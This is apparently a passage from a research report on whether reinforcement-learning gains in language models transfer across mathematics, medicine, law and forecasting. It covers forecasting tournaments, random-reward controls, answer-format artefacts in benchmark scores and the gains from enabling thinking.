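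In spring 2026, Metaculus ran a more direct test by giving the same 99 questions to a team of bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. The bot team scored −1.25 relative to the professionals (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. But nine of the ten professionals individually finished ahead of every bot. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

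These rankings are strong evidence of what AI forecasting systems can do but weak evidence about outcome-based training, because many of the systems combine general-purpose models with elaborate research and pool the models' forecasts. Mantic beat most professional forecasters in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup before it had fine-tuned any model for forecasting.

### Trading profits

A forecaster can be less accurate than a market overall and still make money by finding some of the market's mistakes. Turtel and colleagues simulated this by buying one share on each of their 1,265 test questions. A share pays $1 if the chosen side wins. If the market gives an event a 40% chance and the model gives it 55%, the simulation buys a "yes" share for 41 cents, including one cent for trading costs. The expected profit is 14 cents if the model's probability is right, and the expected loss is one cent if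 the market's probability is right.

The ensemble of seven ReMax forecasts made a profit of $52 on purchases of $433, a 12% return, while o1 made $39. Almost all of the ensemble's profit came from questions the market priced between 40 and 60 cents. When the price was far from 50 cents, the ensemble did no better than chance.

Each additional cent per share in trading costs would reduce the profit by $12.65, and about four more cents would wipe it out. The simulation also assumes that a share was available at the last quoted price. In a market with little trading, that price may be out of date, and a larger order would push it up. A 12% return on single shares therefore doesn't mean that someone could earn 12% on a million dollars.

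Real trades avoid those assumptions but introduce a selection problem, because people hear mostly about the winners. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, a gain of about 55,000 times. With fair bets and no skill, the chance of such a gain is at most 1 in 55,000. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, picked from everyone who had traded there, so it is weaker evidence of skill than the same gain by a trader chosen in advance. FutureSearch's reported 6% gain on $100,000 since June covers only about three months. A complete record of trades, after costs, from systems chosen before trading began would be more convincing.

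### Short and long horizons

Live training is practical when questions resolve the next day. If they take a year, a developer can still issue new questions every day, but each reward will be for a forecast made by a year-old version of the model. The current model might no longer make the same mistakes.

Backtesting lets developers train a model without waiting for questions to resolve, but it still limits how far ahead those questions can look. In December 2026, a developer could train a model with a July 2025 cutoff on questions that took up to about 17 months to resolve. Training on ten-year questions would require a model whose training data ended by 2016. Newer models make the problem worse because their pretraining data may include the outcomes of older questions. Chandak and colleagues note that any fixed set of forecasting questions therefore becomes less useful as newer models are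 released.

Developers therefore train mostly on short horizons. *Future-as-Label* used questions that resolved within days or weeks, and Han and colleagues used next-day questions. Some skills that help with short-term questions, such as finding the latest weather forecast for Dallas, are of little use for predicting the next decade, but others, such as estimating how often similar events happen, could be useful at any horizon.

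In AlphaBet, training on several dates instead of one improved the Brier score by 0.017 for forecasts within three days of the outcome and by 0.072 for those more than 14 days ahead. This shows that practice at a range of dates helps with forecasts a few weeks ahead, but it doesn't show whether practice over weeks helps with forecasts years ahead.

Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster-8B on questions that resolve as late as 2028 by checking whether its probabilities were consistent with one another. They report improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures in their summary, but the averages in their detailed results are only 15% and 4%. The model also got worse at making the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Even consistent probabilities can be inaccurate, since a model that answers 50% for both passes that check without any ability to forecast.

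Evidence from people is only indirectly relevant. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. People who are good at short-term forecasting may also be good at forecasting most of a year ahead, but the study didn't test whether short-term practice improves long-term forecasting.

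Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with Forecasting Research Institute staff, lists long-term forecasts among the open problems. It notes that human and AI superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI has since solved one. One surprise is weak evidence against a 5% forecast, but repeated errors in the same direction are more worrying. Starting from how often something has happened before works well for most questions that resolve within weeks. A model rewarded only on such questions could learn to rely on past rates even where those rates are changing, and it would receive no correction until the long-term questions resolved.

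## Running an experiment that can show transfer

Comparing finished models can't show whether mathematics training makes a model better at medicine or law, because the models also differ in size, data and training recipe. An experiment has to start several runs from the same model and change one factor at a time. It also needs a control run with a meaningless reward, which many experiments leave out.

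### Five copies of one model

The table describes a minimal experiment, with invented scores on a test of written medical answers.

| Copy | Training questions | What earns the reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Nothing | 50 |
| B | Mathematics | Correct answers | 57 |
| C | Mathematics | A coin toss | 55 |
| D | Medicine | Correct answers | 62 |
| E | Medicine | A coin toss | 56 |

Copy B scores 7 points more than copy A, which looks like transfer from mathematics to medicine. But copy C gained 5 points from rewards that had nothing to do with correctness. Training may have strengthened some useful habit that the model already had. Only the remaining 2 points depend on checking the mathematics:

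effect of correct rewards = score with correct rewards − score with random rewards

For medicine's own reward, the same subtraction gives 62 − 56 = 6 points.

Researchers should train all four copies with the same number of questions, updates and sampled answers. The test should use a format that none of the copies practised, whereas Med-RLVR was trained on one multiple-choice exam and tested on another. Researchers should also repeat each training run. On a test the size of MedQA's, with 1,273 questions and accuracy near 60%, the difference between two runs' scores has a standard error of about 1.9 points if their errors are independent. A single comparison therefore could not reliably detect a 2-point effect, even before allowing for random variation in training.

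### Eighteen released models

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 released models with the models their developers had started from on 16 benchmarks: four in mathematics, seven in programming and five in what it calls knowledge-intensive reasoning. The last five are PubMedQA and MedQA for medicine, LegalBench for law, FinBench for finance and TabFact for judging whether a table supports a statement.

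On average, the trained models gained 2.87 points on tests from their training domains and lost 3.19 points on tests from other domains. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in programming, but lost 0.27 on the five knowledge benchmarks.

Out-of-domain changes varied widely across the 18 models, from −27.89 to +24.34 points, and six models improved. If each model counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −9.7 to +3.3 for the average out-of-domain change and from about −3.1 to +8.9 for the in-domain one, so neither average is clearly different from zero. Hu and colleagues report many statistically significant changes, but their tests treat the questions as the sample. The tests can therefore show that particular models changed, but not how reinforcement learning affects a typical model.

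Their second experiment is closer to the design above. They trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, each on 40,000 questions from a single subject (mathematics, code or general knowledge). The table gives accuracy in percent on the knowledge benchmarks and one mathematics test.

| Benchmark | Before training | After mathematics | After code | After knowledge |
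|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| PubMedQA | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| LegalBench | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| TabFact | 66.8 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| FinBench | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

None of the three models made a statistically significant gain on the combined tests outside its own domain. The knowledge-trained model improved significantly in mathematics but got significantly worse in its own domain, even though its average training reward rose by 71% in relative terms. A faulty verifier probably didn't cause the decline, because a manual check found that 97% of sampled rewards were correct. The training questions came from Su and colleagues' multi-subject exam set, and the reward required the answer to match the reference text. The model could therefore have learned to word its answers like the reference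 text without learning anything useful for the five benchmarks.

The loss is also concentrated in FinBench, where all three models did worse, and MedQA, where the starting model already scored close to chance. PubMedQA scores improved and LegalBench scores barely changed. A model with 1.5 billion parameters may have too little medical knowledge for better reasoning to help.

### Unreadable answers

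Some of the scores in *Breaking Barriers* are too low to measure knowledge. Fino1-8B, a model trained on financial questions, fell from 32.6% to 12.8% on PubMedQA. (The paper's text gives 3.26% and 1.28%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) Each PubMedQA question has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%. A score far below that usually means that the grading program couldn't find an answer in many of the responses.

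The same problem affects the largest out-of-domain gain. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's score on TabFact rose from 4.3% to 64.7% after reinforcement learning. TabFact questions have only two possible answers, so the first score is far below chance, and the model had presumably learned to give its answer in a readable form. Skywork-o1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact and from 26.6% to 2.5% on MedQA.

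These failures can create false evidence of transfer as well as hide real transfer. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics alone, its MedQA score rose from 20.1% to 53.5%. Learning that much medicine from mathematics problems is not plausible. A simple decomposition shows what may have happened:

accuracy = share of readable answers × accuracy among readable answers

If the original model gave a readable answer to 38% of the questions and got 53% of those right, it would score 20%. Making every answer readable would then raise the score to 53% with no change in medical ability. Researchers should report the share of answers that are readable and the share of readable answers that are correct, both before and after training.

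Training runs with apparently identical settings can give opposite results on medical questions. Hu and colleagues trained the small reasoning model on mathematics for one pass through the data, then did a longer run and tested it at the same point. The model scored 26.1% on MedQA before training, 23.3% in the first run and 30.8% in the second. The first run alone would have suggested that the training harmed medical performance, and the second that it helped. Scores on MATH-500 also differed, at 87.1% in the first run and 72.6% in the second.

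### Crossing prompts with rewards

Yin and colleagues varied the training prompts and the reward separately. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no instruction training, and trained it with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts in every run. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions in several subjects or ordinary chat requests, and the reward came from a verifier or a reward model.

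The table gives scores in percent. HumanEval tests programming. The AlpacaEval score is the share of replies that a judge model preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 43.4 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 43.4 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 49.0 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
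| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 38.9 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 45.5 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 49.0 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Chat training scored 79.2% on MATH-500 and mathematics RLVR scored 79.8%, a difference of three problems out of 500, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. RLVR did somewhat better on the AIME exams, averaging 14.3% against 11.7% for chat training.

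The choice of reward mattered more for conversation. Replacing the verifier with the reward model raised the AlpacaEval score by 4.4 points when training on mathematics prompts and by 12.7 points when training on web questions. Two correct answers to a broad question may differ in clarity or completeness, whereas a competition problem leaves little to judge besides the answer. With the same reward model, the AlpacaEval score was 34.3% after training on mathematics, 47.8% after web questions and 61.2% after chat.

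One combination is missing because a verifier can't grade chat requests that have no reference answer, so the experiment can't separate the two factors for the prompts where the reward seems to matter most. The size of the chat-trained model's advantage also depends on the judge. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the mathematics-RLVR model scored 8.9% and the chat-trained model scored 21.9%. The order stayed the same, but the gap shrank from 31 points to 13.

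Yin and colleagues checked whether their MATH-500 gains came from better formatting. Only 1.8% of the original model's responses had sound reasoning but a misformatted answer, and reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% after training. This is good evidence that the model's mathematics improved on this test.

The programming gains are harder to interpret. The mathematics-RLVR model scored 7.3% on HumanEval after one pass through the training data and 81.1% by the fifth. The researchers attribute the early scores mostly to learning the response format. On MBPP, another programming test, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 9.8% until they changed how the grader handled line breaks, which raised its score to 43.1%. Without that correction, the gain from mathematics RLVR would have looked like 55 points instead of 23.

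None of the tests covered medicine, law or forecasting. The closest was GPQA Diamond, whose science questions require a lot of knowledge, and neither verifier-trained model improved on it. But it has only 198 questions, and two runs of another configuration scored 4 points apart on it.

### How both results can hold

Both studies found gains in programming after mathematics training. Their other tests differed. Hu and colleagues tested medical, legal and financial questions, while Yin and colleagues tested conversation, so gains on one set of tests don't contradict losses on the other.

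Their starting models also differed. Qwen3-4B-Base hadn't learned to hold a conversation, and 25.6% of its replies on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, hit the length limit. After mathematics RLVR, only 3.2% did. Part of the rise from 4.3% to 29.9% on AlpacaEval may therefore come from learning to answer the request and stop. When Yin and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already converse, mathematics RLVR raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8% to 23.3%, while chat training with the reward model raised it to 35.1%. Most of Hu and colleagues' starting models could already follow instructions, so they had less to gain from learning this.

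Another explanation is that mathematics and code use similar kinds of reasoning. Hu and colleagues had one model solve sample questions and another label each step by type, such as planning, calculating or checking. By their measure of difference, mathematics and code were 0.18 apart, mathematics and knowledge questions 0.29, and code and knowledge questions 0.69. But the knowledge benchmarks differed from one another by only 0.19 on average, and training on knowledge questions still didn't help with them. Questions that call for the same sequence of steps can still require completely different facts.

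A model can still show transfer after extensive instruction training. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples, then used reinforcement learning on one domain at a time. Mathematics training raised the GPQA Diamond score from 42.7% to 58.5%, while science training raised it only to 53.8%. The researchers suggest that the test depends more on logic and calculation than on scientific knowledge. However, the mathematics run used about four times as much computing time as the science run for the same 400 steps.

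If that explanation is right, mathematics training should help more with working out a drug dose than with recognising a disease from a rash. None of these experiments separated these two kinds of question. Testing them separately, with matched computing time, could show which parts of medicine benefit.

### Random and wrong rewards

The random-reward control matters because some models improve a great deal without any useful reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same mathematics problems and changed only the reward rule. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

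| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

By the subtraction above, correct rewards contributed only 29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points. A researcher who ran only the first version would have attributed the whole gain to the answer key. By contrast, OLMo2-7B improved significantly only with correct answers, and random or wrong rewards generally left Llama models no better or made them worse.

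A coin toss favours no answer on average, so something else must determine the direction of learning. In the revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues trace it to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 5% reaches the upper limit at 6%, but a token at 90% can't reach its limit, which would be 108%. The rule therefore restrains rare tokens more than common ones, which can strengthen the model's existing tendencies.

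One such habit was writing Python code while reasoning, without running it. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers before training and in about 90% or more afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. If those accuracies had stayed the same, increasing the share with code from 65% to 90% would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to 57.6%. Random rewards added 21 points, not 8, so more frequent use of code can't explain the full gain unless the answers with code also became more accurate.

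Memorisation may account for some of the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable reinforcement-learning results to test questions in the training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that meaningless rewards activate memorised shortcuts. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead concludes that clipped training on random rewards extracts little information from the reward and mostly changes entropy, or how widely a model spreads its choices.

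Newer questions reduce the risk of memorisation. On the 2024 AIME, Shao and colleagues measured gains of 15.3 points with correct rewards and 10.2 with random ones. On the 2025 exam, which was written after the models' knowledge cutoffs, correct rewards did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Yin and colleagues did not include a random-reward run. Their chat-trained model may have improved at mathematics because the reward model gave good reasoning higher scores, or because almost any reward would have brought out abilities that Qwen3 already had. A random-reward control would be especially useful for experiments like Med-RLVR and LegalSearch-R1, which also started from Qwen models.

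### Sampling budgets, refusals and memorised questions

A well-designed training run can still produce a misleading gain if researchers test the trained and untrained models differently. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, retested several released models with the same sampling budget, prompts and verifier. On the 2024 AIME, Open-RS3's score fell from a reported 46.7% to 30.9%, STILL-3's from 39.3% to 31.5% and DeepScaleR's from 43.1% to 38.5%. All three are among the 18 models in *Breaking Barriers*. Retesting could also raise scores, as it did by 6 points for one Nemotron model on another mathematics test.

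**Sampling budgets** strongly affect scores because a weak model often succeeds if it can try many times. A model that solves a problem in 10% of its attempts has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 32. Giving only the trained model 32 attempts would make it look far better than the original. Even with equal budgets, the trained model's advantage can shrink as the number of attempts increases. Yin and colleagues' trained models beat the original on the 2026 AIME when each had one attempt. With 32 attempts, the original solved 36.7% of the problems, compared with 30.0% for mathematics RLVR and 26.7% for chat training. One problem is worth 3.3 points, so these differences are small, but they don't suggest that training made many new problems solvable.

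Refusals can also distort the result. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 medical questions and gets 240 right. After training, it also answers the other 400 and gets 40 of them right. Its score rises from 24% to 28%, but it gives 360 more wrong answers, which could easily be worse for patients than admitting uncertainty.

Tu and colleagues recommend comparing two models' accuracy on the questions both attempted. In their factual test, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered and DeepSeek-R1 left 81. R1 was also more accurate on the shared questions (34.6% versus 27.5%). A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model left 103 unanswered, down from 1,136 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but was less accurate on the shared questions (10.0% versus 12.5%). A model of the same size trained by imitation left 102 unanswered, so reinforcement learning isn't the only possible cause of the drop in unanswered questions.

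Researchers can detect **memorised questions** by giving a model part of each problem and having it write the rest and answer it. When Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80%, Qwen3-14B-Base correctly answered 58.2% of MATH-500 problems but none from the 2025 AIME. A small Llama model correctly answered 2.8% of the MATH-500 problems and none from the AIME. Yin and colleagues' main model belongs to the same Qwen3 family, so its MATH-500 gains are weaker evidence of new reasoning than gains on recent exams. Researchers could use the same test on medical exams and published court judgments.

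Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard of matched sampling budgets, results for several numbers of attempts and at least three repeated runs. They also want researchers to report refusals and calibration, test any judge model with differently worded instructions and include at least one benchmark with no sign of memorisation.

### Training on more subjects

Developers who want a model to improve in many fields can train it on many fields. For *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected about 230,000 web questions in subjects including physics, finance and history, each with a short reference answer. They removed questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash got right in all eight attempts or wrong in all eight. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier then compared each model's answers with the references.

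They also trained on the mathematics questions alone, which lets us estimate how much the other subjects added. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, scored 47.7% on MMLU-Pro. Training on mathematics raised this to 56.9% and training on all subjects raised it to 58.9%, so mathematics alone produced about 80% of the gain. On SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines, the corresponding scores were 26.7%, 29.8% and 34.2%, so mathematics alone produced only about 40% of the gain.

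Even the share of the gain from mathematics training may not be transfer of reasoning. Qwen's instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 57.0% on MMLU-Pro and 30.7% on SuperGPQA, about the same as the mathematics-trained version. Learning to follow the test's instructions could account for much of both gains.

Ma and colleagues also report MMLU-Pro scores by subject, including scores for SimpleRL, a model that other researchers trained on mathematics from the same starting point.

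| Model | Law | Health | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 25.5 | 46.6 | 58.9 |
| Instruction-tuned version | 31.3 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| SimpleRL | 30.8 | 53.1 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | 32.1 | 57.8 | 75.5 |

SimpleRL gained 5 points in law and 6.5 in health without training on either, but this is weak evidence that mathematical reasoning carried over. The instruction-tuned version gained more in both subjects. SimpleRL also lost 3.5 points in mathematics, the subject it did train on, despite large gains on other mathematics tests, so answer format probably affected its scores. These scores also do not measure written advice.

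The choice of verifier affected training less than the error rates would suggest. Among 50,000 answers that Gemini judged correct, a rule-based checker accepted 22.2% and the trained verifier accepted 78.7%. Over 120 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's MMLU-Pro score rose from 51.6% to 58.1% with the rule-based checker and to 60.1% with the trained verifier. Rejecting most correct answers reduced the gain by about a quarter. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that a verifier can reject many right answers without ruining training.

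*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) describes VeriFree, a method that removes the verifier altogether. The model writes its reasoning, and the program then appends the reference answer and calculates how probable the model considers it:

reward = probability of the reference answer, given the question and the reasoning

If one chain of thought makes "pulmonary embolism" 60% probable and another makes it 10% probable, their rewards are 0.6 and 0.1. A verifier that required an exact match would give each sampled answer a reward of 0 or 1, which would average out to the same values. VeriFree therefore removes some noise, and it also avoids running a verifier. According to the paper's abstract, it matches or beats verifier-based training on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SuperGPQA.

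VeriFree still depends on reference answers, so it doesn't extend training to questions without them. It may also give good reasoning too little reward when a correct answer can be worded in several ways. If the reference is "heart attack", reasoning that leads the model to write "myocardial infarction" may get little reward. One reference per question was enough in the VeriFree experiments, but those didn't include training on open consultations or legal essays. Training the same model on the same medical questions with VeriFree and with a verifier would help show how much the verifier's mistakes weaken training.

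## Comparing gains across the three domains

If gains from reinforcement learning depend on checkable answers, models should have gained more on exam questions than on consultations, and more on naming a statute than on writing an essay. Testing this requires comparing gains on very different tests, and the result depends heavily on the scale used to measure them.

### Points, errors and odds

Gains in percentage points are misleading when starting scores differ. If a model improves from 60% to 80% on one exam and from 90% to 95% on another, the first gain is four times as large in percentage points, but the model has halved its error rate on both exams.

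| Accuracy | Gain in points | Errors per 100 questions | Errors removed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% → 80% | 20 | 40 → 20 | 50% | 2.7 |
| 90% → 95% | 5 | 10 → 5 | 50% | 2.1 |

The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If accuracy rises from p to q,

odds ratio = [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

The odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of 4/1.5 = 2.7 on the first exam and 19/9 = 2.1 on the second. The first gain is four times as large in percentage points, the same size in the share of errors removed, and somewhat larger in odds.

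Real scores show the same problem. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* gives results for six general-purpose models from 2026 with thinking off and on. On average, thinking raised accuracy by 10.0 points on MedXpertQA (from 44.5% to 54.5%) and by only 4.7 on MedQA (from 90.6% to 95.3%). But it removed half the errors on MedQA and 18% of those on MedXpertQA.

Scores for written answers also depend on how strict the grader is. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had six judge models grade the same solutions to German law cases. One judge gave 41.9 out of 100 to Qwen3-235B and 69.3 to Claude Opus 4.7, while a more lenient judge gave them 54.1 and 81.5. The gap is 27.4 points under both judges, but a model that improved from the lower score to the higher would close 47% of the distance to full marks under the first judge and 60% under the second.

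### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain expresses an improvement as the extra pretraining compute that would have produced it. In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated it for early reasoning models. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of a family of ordinary models, found the compute at which the curve reaches each reasoning model's score, and divided that by the compute of the model's ordinary counterpart.

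On GPQA Diamond, the improvement from GPT-4o to o1 was equivalent to training GPT-4o with about nine times the compute. Across three science and mathematics tests, estimates of this multiplier for OpenAI and Anthropic models ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a long thinking budget, the multiplier was four times as large on a mock AIME exam as on GPQA Diamond.

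These estimates are rough. Epoch AI had to assume, for example, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. It also lacked the data to fit curves for the Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok families.

The scale has a further problem when the tests come from different fields. Suppose the curve is logistic, so that the natural logarithm of the odds rises by b with each tenfold increase in compute. Then

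compute-equivalent gain = 10^(ln(odds ratio) / b)

An improvement from 60% to 80% corresponds to 9.6 times the compute if b is 1, and 92 times if b is 0.5. A large compute-equivalent gain may therefore mean only that extra pretraining barely raises scores on that test. Forecasting could be such a case. *Can LLMs Predict the Future* (2026) tested six models on prediction-market questions without letting them search. The best barely beat a forecast based on how often such events happen, and beyond a certain level more capable models did no better. On a curve that flat, even a small improvement would correspond to a very large increase in compute.

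### Thinking on and off

Comparing one model with thinking on and off removes differences in size and pretraining data. But the model has usually already had reinforcement learning in both modes, so the comparison measures what thinking adds when the model answers a question, not what reinforcement learning taught it. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gains. If so, each would account for a factor of about 3.2 in a tenfold gain.

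The two effects can also differ greatly. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), thinking improved Qwen3's accuracy by about 5 points. On a separate test set, the untrained model scored 20.1% with reasoning. The same model scored 63.4% after being fine-tuned to answer directly, and the best version trained with reinforcement learning scored 67.5%. Much of the rise from 20.1% may come from learning to answer in a usable form.

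Models don't always stop reasoning when thinking is turned off. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) describes models that keep reasoning after being told not to. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) notes that the lowest setting of one Gemini model still allows a little reasoning, and that thinking modes from different providers use different amounts. Both problems can make the measured gain too small.

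The table compares the same or closely matched models. The medical rows show averages for the six models in the *KMed-31B Technical Report*. The mathematics row comes from *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025), the German rows from *BenGER* and the LEXam row from Fan and colleagues. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested models on the admission test for American law schools, which covers logic and reading but no law.

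| Test | Answer format | Check | Models | Starting score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: GSM8K word problems | Written number | Reference answer | Several, 2025 or earlier | About 75% or more | About 15 |
| Medicine: MedXpertQA | Letter | Answer key | Six from 2026 | 44.5% | 10.0 |
| Medicine: NEJM AI specialist exams | Letter | Answer key | Six from 2026 | 76.0% | 5.3 |
| Medicine: MedQA | Letter | Answer key | Six from 2026 | 90.6% | 4.7 |
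| Medicine: JAMA clinical cases | Letter | Answer key | Six from 2026 | 79.6% | 2.9 |
| Medicine: HealthBench Professional | Written reply | Judge with physicians' criteria | Six from 2026 | 49.3 | 4.6 |
| Medicine: HealthBench Hard | Written reply | Judge with physicians' criteria | Six from 2026 | 29.2 | 2.5 |
| Logic: LSAT logical reasoning | Letter | Answer key | GPT-5 | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Law: German legal principles | Short written answer | Judge with marking scheme | Qwen3-235B | 63.3 | 4.0 |
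| Law: German case solutions | Essay | Judge with marking scheme | Qwen3-235B | 37.8 | 3.5 |
| Law: LEXam | Essay | Three judges with professor's answer | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.0 | 0.5 |
| Forecasting: Metaculus | Probabilities | Outcome | GPT-5.1 | 4.6 peer points | 6.8 |
| Forecasting: Metaculus | Probabilities | Outcome | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2 peer points | 2.7 |

Several cells are empty:

- **Mathematics** has no matched pair from 2026. An easy test wouldn't help, because Gemma-4-31B-IT already scores 97.4% on MATH-500 with thinking off.
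- **Law** has no usable pair for exam questions about law, since the token limit spoiled Shin's comparison. It also has none for predicting statutes, charges or sentences.
- **Forecasting** has no pair in which one version clearly does no reasoning. Metaculus compared standard bots with higher-reasoning ones, and some standard versions may reason too.

No model appears in all three domains. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested six reasoning models on mathematical, medical and legal questions, but they studied confidence and did not include non-reasoning versions of the models or any forecasting questions.

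### Whether the gains rise with checkability

Measured in points, gains on the medical tests differ more among tests with the same type of check than between the two types. The tests with answer keys gained between 2.9 and 10.0 points, while the two graded against criteria gained 2.5 and 4.6.

Gains do rise with checkability, however, when measured by the share of errors removed. Thinking removed 14% to 50% of the errors on the medical exams, but it closed only 4% and 9% of the distance to a perfect score on HealthBench and 1% to 11% on the legal tests that judges graded.

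But this assumes that a perfect score is possible. Physicians disagree over HealthBench's criteria, so the best achievable score may be well below 100. If it were 70 on HealthBench Professional, thinking would have closed 22% of the remaining gap, the same share as on the specialist exams.

The legal gains are also uncertain. The German essay comparison has only about 30 solutions per model, and the marks that three human reviewers gave the same solution typically spanned 24 points. The two versions of Qwen3-235B were trained separately after pretraining, so thinking isn't the only difference between them.

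Forecasting gains are measured on a different scale from those in medicine and law. Metaculus scores each bot against the others, using the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. GPT-5.1 scored 6.8 points more with higher reasoning than in its standard version, which means it gave the actual outcomes roughly 7% more probability. The higher-reasoning version scored better in all eight pairs that Metaculus tested. If reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 256, but the pairs weren't independent because all the bots answered the same questions.

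A good procedure may replace some of this reasoning. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), an ordinary search agent using GPT-5.4 did much worse at low reasoning effort. Reasoning effort made much less difference to an agent that had to break each question into parts.

### Training on both kinds of reward

The separate copies of KMed-31B allow a more direct comparison of rewards. With thinking off, the largest gain was on HealthBench Hard, whose answers are the hardest of the three tests to check. The best copy for that test gained 23.1 points, 7.6 from imitation and 15.5 from reinforcement learning with rubric rewards. The best copy for MedXpertQA gained 2.8 points on that test, and the best copy for MedQA gained 1.3.

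Length explains much of this. The developers also calculated a score that penalises long replies:

adjusted score = score − 7.84 × (characters − 2,000) / 1,000

The final combined model gained 18.9 points on HealthBench Hard before the adjustment for length and 6.8 after it. Its replies averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with about 2,600 for the starting model. The adjusted gain is still larger than the 2.5 points on MedXpertQA, but it depends on the size of the length penalty, which is a matter of choice.

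In the thinking version, adjusting for length reversed the ranking of two ways of computing the rubric reward. Adding up marks for individual criteria led to a score of 56.2 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 50.5 when the judge gave one overall rating. After the adjustment, the scores were 3.8 and 31.9, respectively.

Gemma-4-31B-IT had probably been trained extensively on checkable questions before the KMed team started, which would leave less to gain from more of the same training. The small exam gains therefore don't show that answer keys make poor rewards.

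### Rival explanations

Even if gains were clearly larger where answers are easy to check, checkability might not be the cause. Each of the explanations below would predict much the same pattern across domains, so telling them apart requires comparisons within a domain.

Thinking can't supply a fact that the model never learned, so gains should be small on questions that depend on recall, even when the answers are easy to grade. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that thinking improved most models' accuracy on factual questions, especially when answers required combining several facts. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) cites a 72-domain benchmark on which thinking helps little or not at all.

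Ku's results also show that gains can differ between tasks even when answers are checked the same way. Thinking raised Claude Opus 4's score by 3.9 points on logical reasoning and 0.2 on reading comprehension. The comprehension questions come with a passage, so this difference isn't evidence about memory.

A researcher could test this explanation in medicine by giving models the relevant textbook page for a random half of the exam questions. If missing knowledge limits the gain, reasoning should help more on questions with the page than on those without it, even though the answers are checked the same way.

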